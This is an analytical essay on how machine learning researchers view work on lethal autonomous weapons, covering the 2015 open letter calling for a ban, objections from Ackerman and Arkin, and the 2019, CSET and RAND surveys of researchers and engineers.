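# Machine learning researchers' stance on working on lethal autonomous weapons

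## The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks human targets without further human intervention. Machine learning researchers develop much of the technology these weapons need, including software that recognises objects in images or steers pilotless vehicles. Many object to the weapons. In 2015 thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban, in 2018 signatories of a pledge promised not to work on them, and in a 2019 survey most respondents opposed such work. Others in the field think a ban would be a mistake, or at least too early.

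The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", where "engage" means attack. Its example is an armed quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that searches for and kills people who meet criteria set in advance, without a human choosing each victim. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles because humans choose their targets, even though a cruise missile may steer itself most of the way.

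Since the test concerns the decision and not the hardware, the same machine can fall on either side of it. In an interview carried by GBH (2015), Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had the idea for the letter, gave the example of sentry robots in Korea's Demilitarized Zone. They can track a person from two miles away and shoot accurately. In one mode a human has to approve the shot, but Russell said the robot can be switched to fire by itself.

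### Four stances that are easy to confuse

"AI researchers oppose killer robots" can mean at least four things: that researchers want governments to ban the weapons, that they disapprove of colleagues who build them, that they refuse to build them themselves, or that they refuse all military work, even supply logistics and mine clearance.

A researcher can support a ban on autonomous weapons, refuse to work on them, or refuse defence money without doing the other two. She can want a treaty and still work on the weapons until there is one, because she thinks her country shouldn't disarm alone. Another researcher can refuse the work as a matter of conscience but think a ban unenforceable. Many who would never work on a targeting system might happily take defence money for medical robots.

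The 2015 letter ends by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, so signing it commits a researcher to supporting one. Signing also commits a researcher, more loosely, to opposing AI weapons work by others, because the letter claims that most AI researchers don't want others to "tarnish their field" by doing it. Signatories did not promise to refuse such work themselves. The letter says only that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons". It leans against refusing all military work, since it says AI can make battlefields safer in many ways, especially for civilians, without new tools for killing people.

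Describing the letter to the press, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said the experts building the technology "don't want anything to do with this" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban*, 2015). That may well have been true of many signatories, but it went further than the letter they signed.

### The argument

In 2015 the signatories judged that autonomous weapons could be deployed within years, in practice if not in law. They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they reasoned, autonomous weapons don't need expensive or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and it would only be a matter of time before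 they reached the black market. The letter lists the buyers as terrorists, dictators who want tighter control of their people, and warlords planning ethnic cleansing. A weapon that selects targets by description would suit the warlords especially well, since the description can be of an ethnic group.

The letter then compares AI researchers to other scientists. Most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and they broadly supported the treaties that prohibit them. Most physicists, according to the letter, supported the treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. AI researchers are in the same position, according to the letter, and if some of them build weapons, a public backlash could deprive everyone of the benefits of AI. Russell had already made a similar argument in April 2015, when he told diplomats in Geneva that the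 AI community was beginning to see the prospect of autonomous weapons as damaging to its reputation, and that several professional associations were moving toward votes on the matter (Human Rights Watch, 2015).

A researcher could have signed the letter out of concern for civilians or for AI's reputation, and it is impossible to tell which from the signature alone.

The letter calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Only governments can impose such a ban, and Russell said in the same interview that he wanted an international treaty. The letter doesn't define "offensive" or "meaningful human control", though both qualifiers matter a great deal. An article in The Conversation drew attention to the word "offensive", which apparently leaves defensive autonomous weapons acceptable. It is not obvious whether a sentry gun is still defensive once an army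 takes it across a border. "Meaningful human control" means that a person, not a machine, makes the real decision to use force, but how much that person must know about the target and how long they must have to think remain in dispute. The vagueness probably helped the letter collect signatures, since people who disagreed about which weapons to ban could still support a ban.

The letter's weakest claim is that most AI researchers have no interest in building autonomous weapons. The signatories cite no survey for it, and Russell's own remarks make it look even weaker. When one critic complained that the letter was an attempt to end the debate, Russell replied, in an exchange reproduced in *An open letter* (2019), that there had been debate, but that the AI and robotics communities had been "mostly blissfully ignorant of this issue". Both claims can be true, because people can have no interest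 in building something they have never thought about. But such indifference is very different from a considered refusal, and researchers who feel it might still accept a good job offer to build these weapons.

### Who signed, and what the numbers can bear

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, helped organise the letter and manages the list of signatories.

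Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the signatories at the launch. Walsh (2015), in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, put the number of researchers at more than 2,700 by 14 August. A later, undated list from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that lobbies for a treaty, has 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other endorsers. The campaign counted 3,037 researchers as of 15 January 2016, so roughly nine in ten of those researchers had signed within three weeks of the launch. The institute's page now shows 34,378 signatures from researchers and others combined.

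AI researchers make up about 15% of the letter's 20,171 signatories. Much of the press attention went to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, none of whom is an AI researcher.

The researchers who signed included much of the field's establishment, so opposition to these weapons was not a fringe view in AI. More than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations signed, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, which reproduces the letter, also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google.

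The list of three thousand researchers who signed the letter does not show what share of the field held their view, because the organisers were recruiting supporters, not sampling a population. Researchers who didn't sign may have disagreed, never heard of the letter, or agreed but kept quiet because they worked for a defence contractor. Each association president signed as an individual, without polling the members. The list also doesn't show which part of the text persuaded each signatory. Estimating the field's opinion would require a survey that selects researchers in advance and reports how many didn't answer.

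### Ackerman's objection

Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, published the first prominent attack on the letter within days. In *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, he had already called a pre-emptive ban a mistake when that organisation proposed one. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* includes long passages of his 2015 article, "We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why".

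Ackerman first argues that a ban won't work. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* summarizes his view as being that a ban would mean nothing to anyone who wants to build the weapons. If they are coming anyway, he wants to know whether they could fight better than human soldiers and kill fewer people on both sides. He thinks they could, because soldiers already follow rules of engagement that resemble a checklist, such as whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it at them, or has fired. He argues that existing sensors can settle these questions. He compares the weapons to self-driving cars, and says it is worth letting a car drive if it is 5% more likely than you to keep you safe, even if it sometimes crashes. He also suggests that if armed robots might reduce casualties, engineers may have a duty to develop them. He adds that he is not in favour of robots killing people,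 and would have signed a letter about that.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine and still called for a ban. The letter they had organised already contains material for answering both points.

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are the precedents for judging whether a ban can work. A ban doesn't have to stop every workshop to be worth having. The Kalashnikov argument depends on mass production by major powers, and a treaty can reach arms companies. Still, Ackerman has a point, and the letter's own reasoning strengthens it. The weapons could spread because they need no rare materials, which also leaves inspectors with very little to look for. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology at California Polytechnic, told Gizmodo he was sympathetic to a ban but found it hard to imagine how one could come about, since "any AI research could be co-opted into the service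 of war".

The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker. A self-driving car's maker and its passenger both want nobody to get hurt, but the letter's dictators and warlords want certain people dead, and a robot that follows rules will follow theirs. Ackerman's argument covers armies that want to obey the law of war, but not the buyers who worried the signatories most.

Gizmodo's writer, who had signed the letter, objected instead that Ackerman had ignored the words "beyond meaningful human control" and discussed only robots that stay within their ethical programming. That objection is fair, but the writer then goes on to discuss rival superhuman AIs outwitting each other in battle, a scenario that is not in the letter.

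### Arkin's objection

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the better version of the casualties argument. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, draws on a piece he published in 2013. Georgia Tech (2015) dates the article to 5 August, and the article links to the reply by Russell, Tegmark and Walsh as a premature call for a ban. Their reply was therefore aimed at Ackerman, and Arkin had seen it when he wrote.

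Arkin calls the record of human soldiers dismal. They take revenge after heavy losses, come to see the enemy as less than human, and misread unclear orders. They are young and frightened, and some enjoy killing. A robot, he argues, does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it, even at the risk of being destroyed. Engineers can build it without anger or fear, and it can combine information from more sources, faster than a soldier can, before it shoots. In a team with human soldiers, it could also record what everyone does and report abuses, and Arkin suspects that its presence alone might improve behaviour.

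Arkin qualifies this claim more than his critics tend to notice. He argues that if robots can eventually exceed humans in respecting humanitarian law, then using them saves civilian lives and may even be a moral duty. He lists unsolved problems, including telling targets from non-targets on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering. The second problem is awkward for Ackerman's checklist, because detecting a rifle is much easier for a sensor than determining whether the man holding it is trying to give himself up. Arkin expects the work to take considerable time. He does not oppose a ban in principle, but he says campaigners would do better to ask for a moratorium, though he finds even that hard to envision. Meanwhile, he wants the research to continue.

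The letter doesn't really answer Arkin, whose argument is about civilian casualties. The signatories grant that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties "for the owner", meaning the owner's troops, but they object that war becomes easier to start when fewer of your own people die in it. In the press, the organisers showed little patience with the casualties argument, though they kept engaging with critics. *Why we should ban killer robots* (Walsh, 2015) addressed the claim that robots will be better at war, and *Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) announced another joint reply, to a former US army officer who had called the letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous".

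The two sides are mostly comparing different things. Arkin compares a robot with a soldier in the same firefight, under a commander who wants to stay within the law. The organisers compare a world full of these weapons with a world without them. Both could be right. If a weapon halves the civilian deaths in each engagement but makes engagements three times as common, total civilian deaths rise by half. Nobody had figures for either quantity in 2015, so the dispute depended on which risk people thought more likely. I think the organisers have the stronger argument about who ends up with the weapons, and that Arkin is right to say nobody had shown that lawful, careful robots are impossible.

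### Where the request stands

Popular Science covered the letter under the headline *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*. Eleven years later, there is no ban. Russell reported in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the weapons exist and that armies already use them in some conflicts. The letter's forecast that they would arrive in "years, not decades" has held up well.

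Some researchers have since moved from asking for a ban to asking for technically informed regulation. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that existing definitions of autonomous weapons cover the wrong systems. The American definition is close to the letter's, and critics say it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The Israeli Harpy, an autonomous munition from the 1980s that homes in on radar, behaves predictably.

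Under their alternative, a system needs extra oversight only if it meets two criteria. First, it must depend on AI methods such as neural networks, with the risks those bring, including misidentified targets, unpredictable escalation, and performance that drifts after deployment or collapses in unfamiliar terrain. Second, the AI must contribute to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, "with or without human oversight". Unlike the letter's definition, this one excludes a simple homing missile but includes a program that recommends targets to an officer. The program is included even though the officer gives the order, because people under time pressure tend to defer to the machine.

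Simmons-Edler and colleagues are equally critical of "meaningful human control", which they say lacks measurable criteria, though they use the phrase themselves when they recommend banning AI systems that give orders to soldiers. They would also ban AI from nuclear launch decisions. For everything else, they want shared testing standards that a voluntary consortium of states would keep revising, instead of a fixed treaty. This is a much smaller request than the 2015 letter's, and a consortium that states can decline to join does little about the warlords the letter warned about.

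The paper is also relevant to Arkin's "if". It describes how a targeting model trained in forests can misidentify vehicles in a desert, and how such failures can go unnoticed until there is fighting. This suggests that an army could sincerely believe it had a robot that outperforms soldiers and be wrong, though it doesn't prove that such a robot is impossible.

In 2015 the signatories feared a public backlash against the profession. Ten years later, Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry more that governments will limit publication, restrict researchers' travel, and make university labs subject to classification rules. They also raise the possibility that civilian researchers could become lawful military targets if armies build on their work. They want universities to disclose military funding and to keep students out of classified projects unless they opt in, which would at least give researchers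 who object a chance to refuse.

States hold the formal talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on rules for the weapons, and *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that a majority of states favoured a legally binding agreement. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The conference president said this work should determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation.

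It is undecided whether the result will be binding. Tegmark complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue". The drafting is due to finish in 2028, and any one of the 128 parties can still block the outcome.

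## The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers chosen without regard to their views, unlike the 2015 letter, which only supporters signed. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general machine learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

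Some people on the list had papers at the 2018 conferences. Others had published there in 2015 and had answered a 2016 survey about progress in AI. The questionnaire took about 17 minutes, and respondents had a one in ten chance of a $250 gift card. Military work was only one topic, alongside AI safety, publication norms, forecasts of AI progress and the countries people wanted to work in. Because the survey covered so many topics, researchers with strong feelings about weapons probably had no special reason to answer it.

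Each respondent saw two of three military applications, picked at random: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and logistics software for the military. The weapons question went to 306 people, so the weapons percentages are shares of 306, not of the 524 in the abstract. The respondent counts for the three applications add up to 876, or 438 people at two applications each. The other 86 of the 524 presumably quit the survey before the military questions, so the response rate for those questions is closer to 14%.

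### The question

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons for that country's military. "Their country" meant the one where they did most of their research, which for many was not the one they grew up in. The survey's definition of these weapons covered any systems "capable of targeting and firing on their own" after a person has switched them on.

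The word "capable" makes this definition broader than the one in the 2015 letter. The definition covers Russell's sentry robot even when the robot is set to wait for a human's approval. It also omits the letter's qualifiers, "offensive" and "beyond meaningful human control". Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles counted, and some of the milder answers may come from people who had a weapon like that in mind and didn't object to it.

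The choice of customer matters too. The 2015 letter warned about warlords and dictators, and few people would admit to wanting to arm them. In the survey question, the buyer was the army of the country where the respondent lived and worked, which for many people is presumably one of the most acceptable buyers. On the other hand, the question gave no reason to want the weapons. It didn't mention a rival army that already had them, or the possibility, raised by Arkin, that a robot might one day spare more civilians than a soldier does.

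The survey had no question about a ban. The closest item, "develop treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons", was one of 13 problems that companies and governments might need to manage over the next ten years. The 157 researchers who rated it gave it an average of 2.47 on a scale from 0 to 3, which tied for sixth on the list and was slightly below the US public's rating of 2.58. This suggests decent support for some kind of treaty, but a researcher who agrees with Arkin could rate preventing misuse as very important and still want the weapons built.

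### The answers

Respondents chose from a five-point scale that runs from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Military logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |
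| Mean | -1.30 | -0.27 | 0.46 |
| Sample size | 306 | 289 | 281 |

Of 306 respondents, 226 opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons and 22 supported it, only two of them strongly. Zhang and colleagues call the respondents "overwhelmingly opposed", which seems fair given the ratio of about ten to one. They also describe the mean response as "more than somewhat oppose", which if anything understates the opposition, since nearly four times as many people were strongly opposed as somewhat opposed. The sampling error on the 58% who were strongly opposed is about five or six points either way.

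Respondents were split on surveillance, with 41% against and 28% in favour. More supported logistics than opposed it, 44% to 14%, even though they had read that the software could help the military buy, store and transport "weapons and food". Only 17 of 281 respondents strongly opposed this use.

The machine learning researchers surveyed objected to some types of military work more than others. Most opposed weapons that can fire on their own, many opposed spying, and few opposed helping an army run its warehouses, though over a third had no opinion on that last use.

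### What opponents said they would do

Respondents who opposed an application were then asked which of a list of actions, if any, they would take if their own organisation decided to research it. They could select as many as they liked.

| Share of opponents who would | Weapons (225 people) | Surveillance (115) | Logistics (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively avoid the project | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| Object to a superior | 69% | 72% | 63% |
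| Sign a petition | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 27% | 18% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 34% | 23% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Do nothing | 1% | 3% | 8% |

(The appendix counts 226 opponents of weapons work in one place and 225 in another. The difference has no effect on any percentage here.)

About three quarters of opponents said they would avoid the project, whichever application they objected to. Avoiding a project requires little sacrifice, at least in a large organisation with other work to do, but resigning can cost people their income. Opponents of weapons work were more than twice as likely as opponents of logistics work to say they would resign or threaten to, although 18% of 40 people is only seven.

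The resignation figure for weapons appears as both 42% and 31%, and both are correct. The 42% is a share of the 225 opponents, or about 95 people, who make up 31% of the 306 respondents who got the weapons question. Zhang and colleagues write that 75% of opponents would avoid the work themselves and that 42% of "those respondents" would resign or threaten to. This could be read as 42% of the 75%, or about 71 people, but the appendix rules out that reading.

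Only opponents got the follow-up question, so nobody knows what the other 80 or so people would have done. The 31% figure is based on counting all of them as people who would stay and keep quiet. That is probably right for the 22 who favoured the work. It is less obviously right for the 44 who neither supported nor opposed it, since a person can have no objection to colleagues building weapons and still not want to build them herself.

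The figure for avoiding the project has the same gap. Three quarters of opponents is 55% of everyone who got the weapons question, which is best read as a minimum for personal refusal. Some of the people who never got the follow-up would presumably refuse too, and an opponent who had ticked "resign" may have seen no point in also ticking "avoid". Only two of the 225 said they would do nothing.

The bigger problem is that the survey offered "resign or threaten to resign from your job" as a single option. An engineer might threaten to resign but stay after a transfer to another team, so it is unclear how many of the 95 people who chose this option would actually leave. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim that a third of researchers would quit over autonomous weapons.

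### Country and workplace

Zhang and colleagues break down the weapons answers by where respondents earned their first degree. The 83 with European degrees were the most opposed, with a mean of -1.46, followed by the 65 with American degrees at -1.24. The 41 with Chinese degrees averaged -0.89, slightly weaker than "somewhat oppose".

The groups are small, and the 0.35-point gap between respondents with American and Chinese degrees has a standard error of about 0.23, so it could easily be due to chance. The 0.57-point gap between those with European and Chinese degrees is harder to attribute to chance, but with this many possible comparisons, an occasional large gap is to be expected.

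Very few respondents worked in China, so the -0.89 also doesn't represent the views of researchers there. A separate question on trust in the US and Chinese militaries went only to people doing research in one of those two countries, and 116 of the 126 answers came from the United States. Most of the 41 were therefore probably judging weapons work for the US military or some other foreign one, and the survey doesn't show what researchers in China thought about arming the People's Liberation Army.

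Academics and people in industry were about equally opposed to working on lethal autonomous weapons. The 234 academics averaged -1.31 and the 82 people in industry averaged -1.29 (some worked in both). On surveillance work for the military, the industry group was more opposed, averaging -0.54 against -0.19 for the academics.

### Trust in militaries, and Project Maven

Part of the opposition could come from distrust of the military. Researchers rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Those working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, below the score of 1 for "not too much trust". In a 2018 survey, the American public gave it 1.56, making it one of the institutions they trusted most with AI. The public answered a slightly different question, about their confidence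 in the military to develop AI, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the American public did, rating it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06.

Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because respondents leaned in favour of the logistics software, which was for the same military. They seem to object to the particular thing they would be handing over. Someone may trust an army with a delivery schedule but not with a robot that kills people.

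The survey also included a question about Google's decision, after employees objected, not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that applies computer vision to military imagery. Of the 453 researchers who got this question, 59% supported the decision and 9% opposed it. The description of the case included the employees' ethical concerns but no argument for keeping the contract, which may have slightly raised support for the decision.

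Maven was an image analysis project, not a weapon that fires on its own, so many respondents evidently object to some military work besides autonomous weapons. Respondents who were more supportive of weapons work were less supportive of Google's exit, by about half a point for each point of difference.

### Can the result be trusted?

A response rate of 17% is high for this kind of survey. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, got 1.4% in its survey of AI professionals, and puts the rate for a RAND survey of software engineers at 1.1%. Still, about five out of six people invited didn't answer, and they may have had different views.

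To check, Zhang and colleagues looked up public information about the respondents and about a random sample of 446 people who hadn't replied. Of the respondents, 80% worked in academia, against 68% of the non-respondents. The respondents were also more junior. A third were still doing a PhD, compared with a fifth of the others, and their average h-index was 14 instead of 20. (A researcher has an h-index of 14 if 14 of her papers have at least 14 citations each.)

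The overrepresentation of academics hardly affects the weapons result, because academics and industry researchers gave nearly identical answers. Reweighting the sample to match the non-respondents would move the mean by less than 0.01. Seniority is a bigger concern, because the published breakdowns don't include citations or career stage. Professors with large labs, and perhaps defence grants to fund them, could be less opposed than their students.

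About 74% of those who answered the weapons question opposed the work. For opposition among everyone on the survey's list to be only 50%, opposition among those who didn't answer would have to be about 46%. Nothing in the comparison of the two groups suggests a gap of nearly 30 points, so the finding that a majority opposes weapons work looks fairly safe. The exact figure of 58% for strong opposition is less certain and shouldn't be quoted as the view of the whole field.

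In a 2022 summary, Zhang and colleagues warn that the survey's sample, drawn from authors at these two conferences, may not represent groups such as product-focused industry researchers, who publish there less. Those are presumably the researchers defence contractors would most like to hire.

The answers about resigning deserve the most doubt, because respondents risked nothing by giving them. Respondents had to imagine that their organisation had "decided to research lethal autonomous weapons". That scenario is realistic at a company but strange at a university, where professors mostly pick their own projects and can avoid a weapons project by not starting one. Doctoral students may not have much of a job to resign from. The follow-up answers are decent evidence of how strongly people felt in 2019, but poor evidence of how many would have left.

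### What has changed since 2019

The survey is now seven years old, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 as their example of an AI system whose release had caused controversy. Their respondents answered more than two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The war could have increased opposition to lethal autonomous weapons by showing what they do to people, or reduced it by making it harder to tell a country under attack that it shouldn't have them. Respondents with European degrees were the most opposed in 2019, but if attitudes have softened anywhere since, Europe is a plausible place.

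Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers who want colleagues to refuse military collaborations, write in *The implicated scientist* (2026) that technology companies used to keep such work as quiet as possible and now announce it. They point to Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones and whose researchers have co-written papers at major AI conferences. Repeating the 2019 survey with the same method might well mean inviting people who build weapons for a living.

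The 2019 question did not ask researchers to suppose that another country was already developing such weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions shifted when respondents were asked to assume that another country was already working on them. Researchers' opinions might shift just as easily. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, identifies people who think a machine should never make life-and-death decisions, however useful that might be to an army. A rival's weapons programme shouldn't change their minds. The 58% who strongly opposed the work in 2019 must include both people like this and others whose answer depended on the circumstances, but there is no way to tell how many of each.

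*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. Asked how governments should change funding for different areas of AI, respondents clearly preferred healthcare and education and showed "much weaker enthusiasm for military AI". That fits the low trust in militaries from 2019, but military AI includes the logistics software that respondents in 2019 were fairly happy with. The paper has no results on autonomous weapons, so we can't tell from it whether opposition to them has grown or shrunk.

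## What other surveys of AI researchers and engineers found

In 2019, 58% of the machine learning researchers asked about work on lethal autonomous weapons were strongly opposed to it. A few months later, researchers at CSET put a broader question to people in the American AI industry: how would they feel about working on an AI project paid for by the US Defense Department? Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, found that 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter felt negative. (Respondents wrote both phrases in the title, one as a reason to take such work and the other as a reason to refuse it.)

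Catherine Aiken told FedScoop that a "pretty significant chunk" of the industry felt strongly about not working with the Pentagon, but "not enough to merit the narrative" of a rift. Differences in who answered and what they were asked about help explain the apparent conflict with the 2019 result.

### Who answered CSET

CSET's respondents were AI professionals, many of whom may never have published a paper. Aiken and colleagues searched LinkedIn for people with skills such as machine learning or computer vision who worked at AI-heavy companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, and 160 responded. Of the 140 who answered the main question, about 53 (38%) answered positively and 33 negatively. The sampling error on the 38% is around eight points.

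A later CSET summary instead dates the survey to 2019 and gives 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%. This is evidently the same survey, because the main percentages match and the summary refers readers to CSET's 2020 paper for the sampling method. The 2020 figures are the better ones to use because they are consistent with each other, since 160 responses from 3,995 people is 4% (or 3% excluding partial responses). A rate of 1.4% would imply nearly 12,000 invitations, three times as many as Aiken and colleagues describe. The 2019 date may come from the two focus groups they held that autumn.

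Even a 4% response rate is very low. Aiken and colleagues removed the references to defence and security from some invitations to test whether the subject was putting people off, and the response rate barely changed. That is mildly reassuring, but people who dislike the Pentagon could still have quit when they reached the questions.

### The same customer, different projects

The most useful part of CSET's survey is an experiment in which each respondent read one of five descriptions, picked at random, of a Defense Department contract that their employer was thinking of bidding for. Two contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, and two were for augmented reality headsets that would make soldiers more effective in battle. In each pair, one contract was for an American effort and the other for a joint effort with allies. The fifth was for improving the department's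 "back-office operations", with no further detail.

Eighteen of the 21 people who read about American disaster relief (86%) were willing to work on the project, compared with 21 of 26 (81%) for the allied version and 8 of 19 (42%) for the American headsets. Across all five contracts, 64% were willing, which implies that about 28 of the 52 people who read about the back office or the allied headsets said yes.

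The groups are tiny, so a result of 8 out of 19 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 20% to 67%. But the gap between disaster relief and headsets is too wide to be due to chance, and the low response rate can't explain it either, because respondents were randomly assigned the description they read. Working with allies instead of for the United States alone made no detectable difference.

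The back-office contract was also less popular than disaster relief, which objections to violence alone wouldn't explain. Boredom may be part of the reason, since some people are unwilling to do a job even when they have no moral objection to it. Respondents picked interesting problems as the top benefit of Defense Department work, and back-office work is unlikely to offer many.

Asked how they would react to the bid, which was for a weather forecasting project, 36% of respondents said they would express interest in joining, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid the project. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least common answers. In 2019, 31% of respondents chose that answer, but they were asked about autonomous weapons, a much more objectionable project.

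One critic has objected that none of the five contracts was for an autonomous weapon. The closest was the headset, and a soldier wearing it still decides whether to shoot. The objection is correct, so CSET's figures cannot show that AI professionals would build such weapons. If anything, they suggest the opposite, because 11 of the 19 people offered the American headset contract weren't willing to take it, and removing the soldier is unlikely to make the job more attractive.

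### Why people would take the work or refuse it

Aiken and colleagues also asked for the most convincing reasons for and against taking the work. About 65% of those who wrote a reason for taking it mentioned doing good, most often for their country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". Others wanted datasets and computing power they couldn't get elsewhere, or funding for research without an immediate commercial use. When they chose from a list, just under half picked the chance to influence the department. These are reasonable grounds for working with a military, and a person can hold them without wanting lethal autonomous weapons.

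On the other side, 59% mentioned harm. Some named autonomous weapons without prompting, along with mass surveillance and war in general. Publishing restrictions, money and bureaucracy came next.

Of the people with positive views, 40% said a bigger threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do Defense Department work. Only three of the 33 people with negative views (9%) said the same, but 45% of them would be more willing if the project were administrative or had no role in combat. Telling objectors about China probably won't recruit many of them, but offering them a different project might. Gallup found that the American public's opinions shift once a rival is building AI weapons, but this may not be true of the engineers who object most.

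Engineers can refuse military work only if they know about it. Only 17% of CSET's respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects, while 63% worked at companies that had held a Defense Department contract since 2015, according to federal contract records. Not knowing matters most in dual-use research, which serves both civilian and military purposes. For example, someone improving image recognition may not know that an army is among the customers.

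### Comfort with machines that kill

RAND, a non-profit research institute, did ask about lethal force without supervision when it surveyed software engineers and other technical staff for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Edwards (2022) reports in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* that 1,178 people answered between December 2020 and April 2021. They were employees of three large software companies, graduates of leading computer science departments, and engineers at defence contractors. Ryseff, who led the study, had named the software companies in the recruitment plan as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

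The U.S. Department of Defense paid for the survey by Ryseff's team. In the *Supporting Statement* requesting approval, officials estimated the cost at $650,000 and said they feared losing access to the best engineers after Google's staff forced the company out of Project Maven. In the statistical plan, *Supporting Statement*, Part B, they assumed that 10% of those invited would respond, but said this might be too pessimistic because the topic would interest engineers. The actual rate was 1.1%. Ryseff's team also never intended to draw a random sample, so the percentages describe the people who answered and may differ considerably from those for the whole profession.

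The researchers described ways the US military might use AI and asked how comfortable respondents were with each. According to RAND's summary, reposted as *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, the scenarios differed in how close the AI was to the fighting, how much damage it would do and how closely people supervised it. By CSET's account, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a person also caused significant concern. About a third of respondents at the three software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses generally. That figure is presumably lower than 71% because it includes uses with a person in charge.

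Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with what RAND classed as protective and non-battlefield uses, including auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters, organising battlefield supply chains and using force to intercept unmanned weapons. RAND's respondents apparently have little objection to machines that destroy other machines, a case the 2019 question left open.

Nearly 90% of respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. If that figure and the 71% both cover the whole sample, at least 60% of respondents supported using force for this purpose but were uncomfortable with a machine killing unsupervised.

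The groups' backgrounds differed more than their views. Almost 20% of the engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with under 2% of those from Silicon Valley. But more than three quarters of each group regarded Russia and China as serious threats, and both the graduates and the software company staff were comfortable with various military uses of AI.

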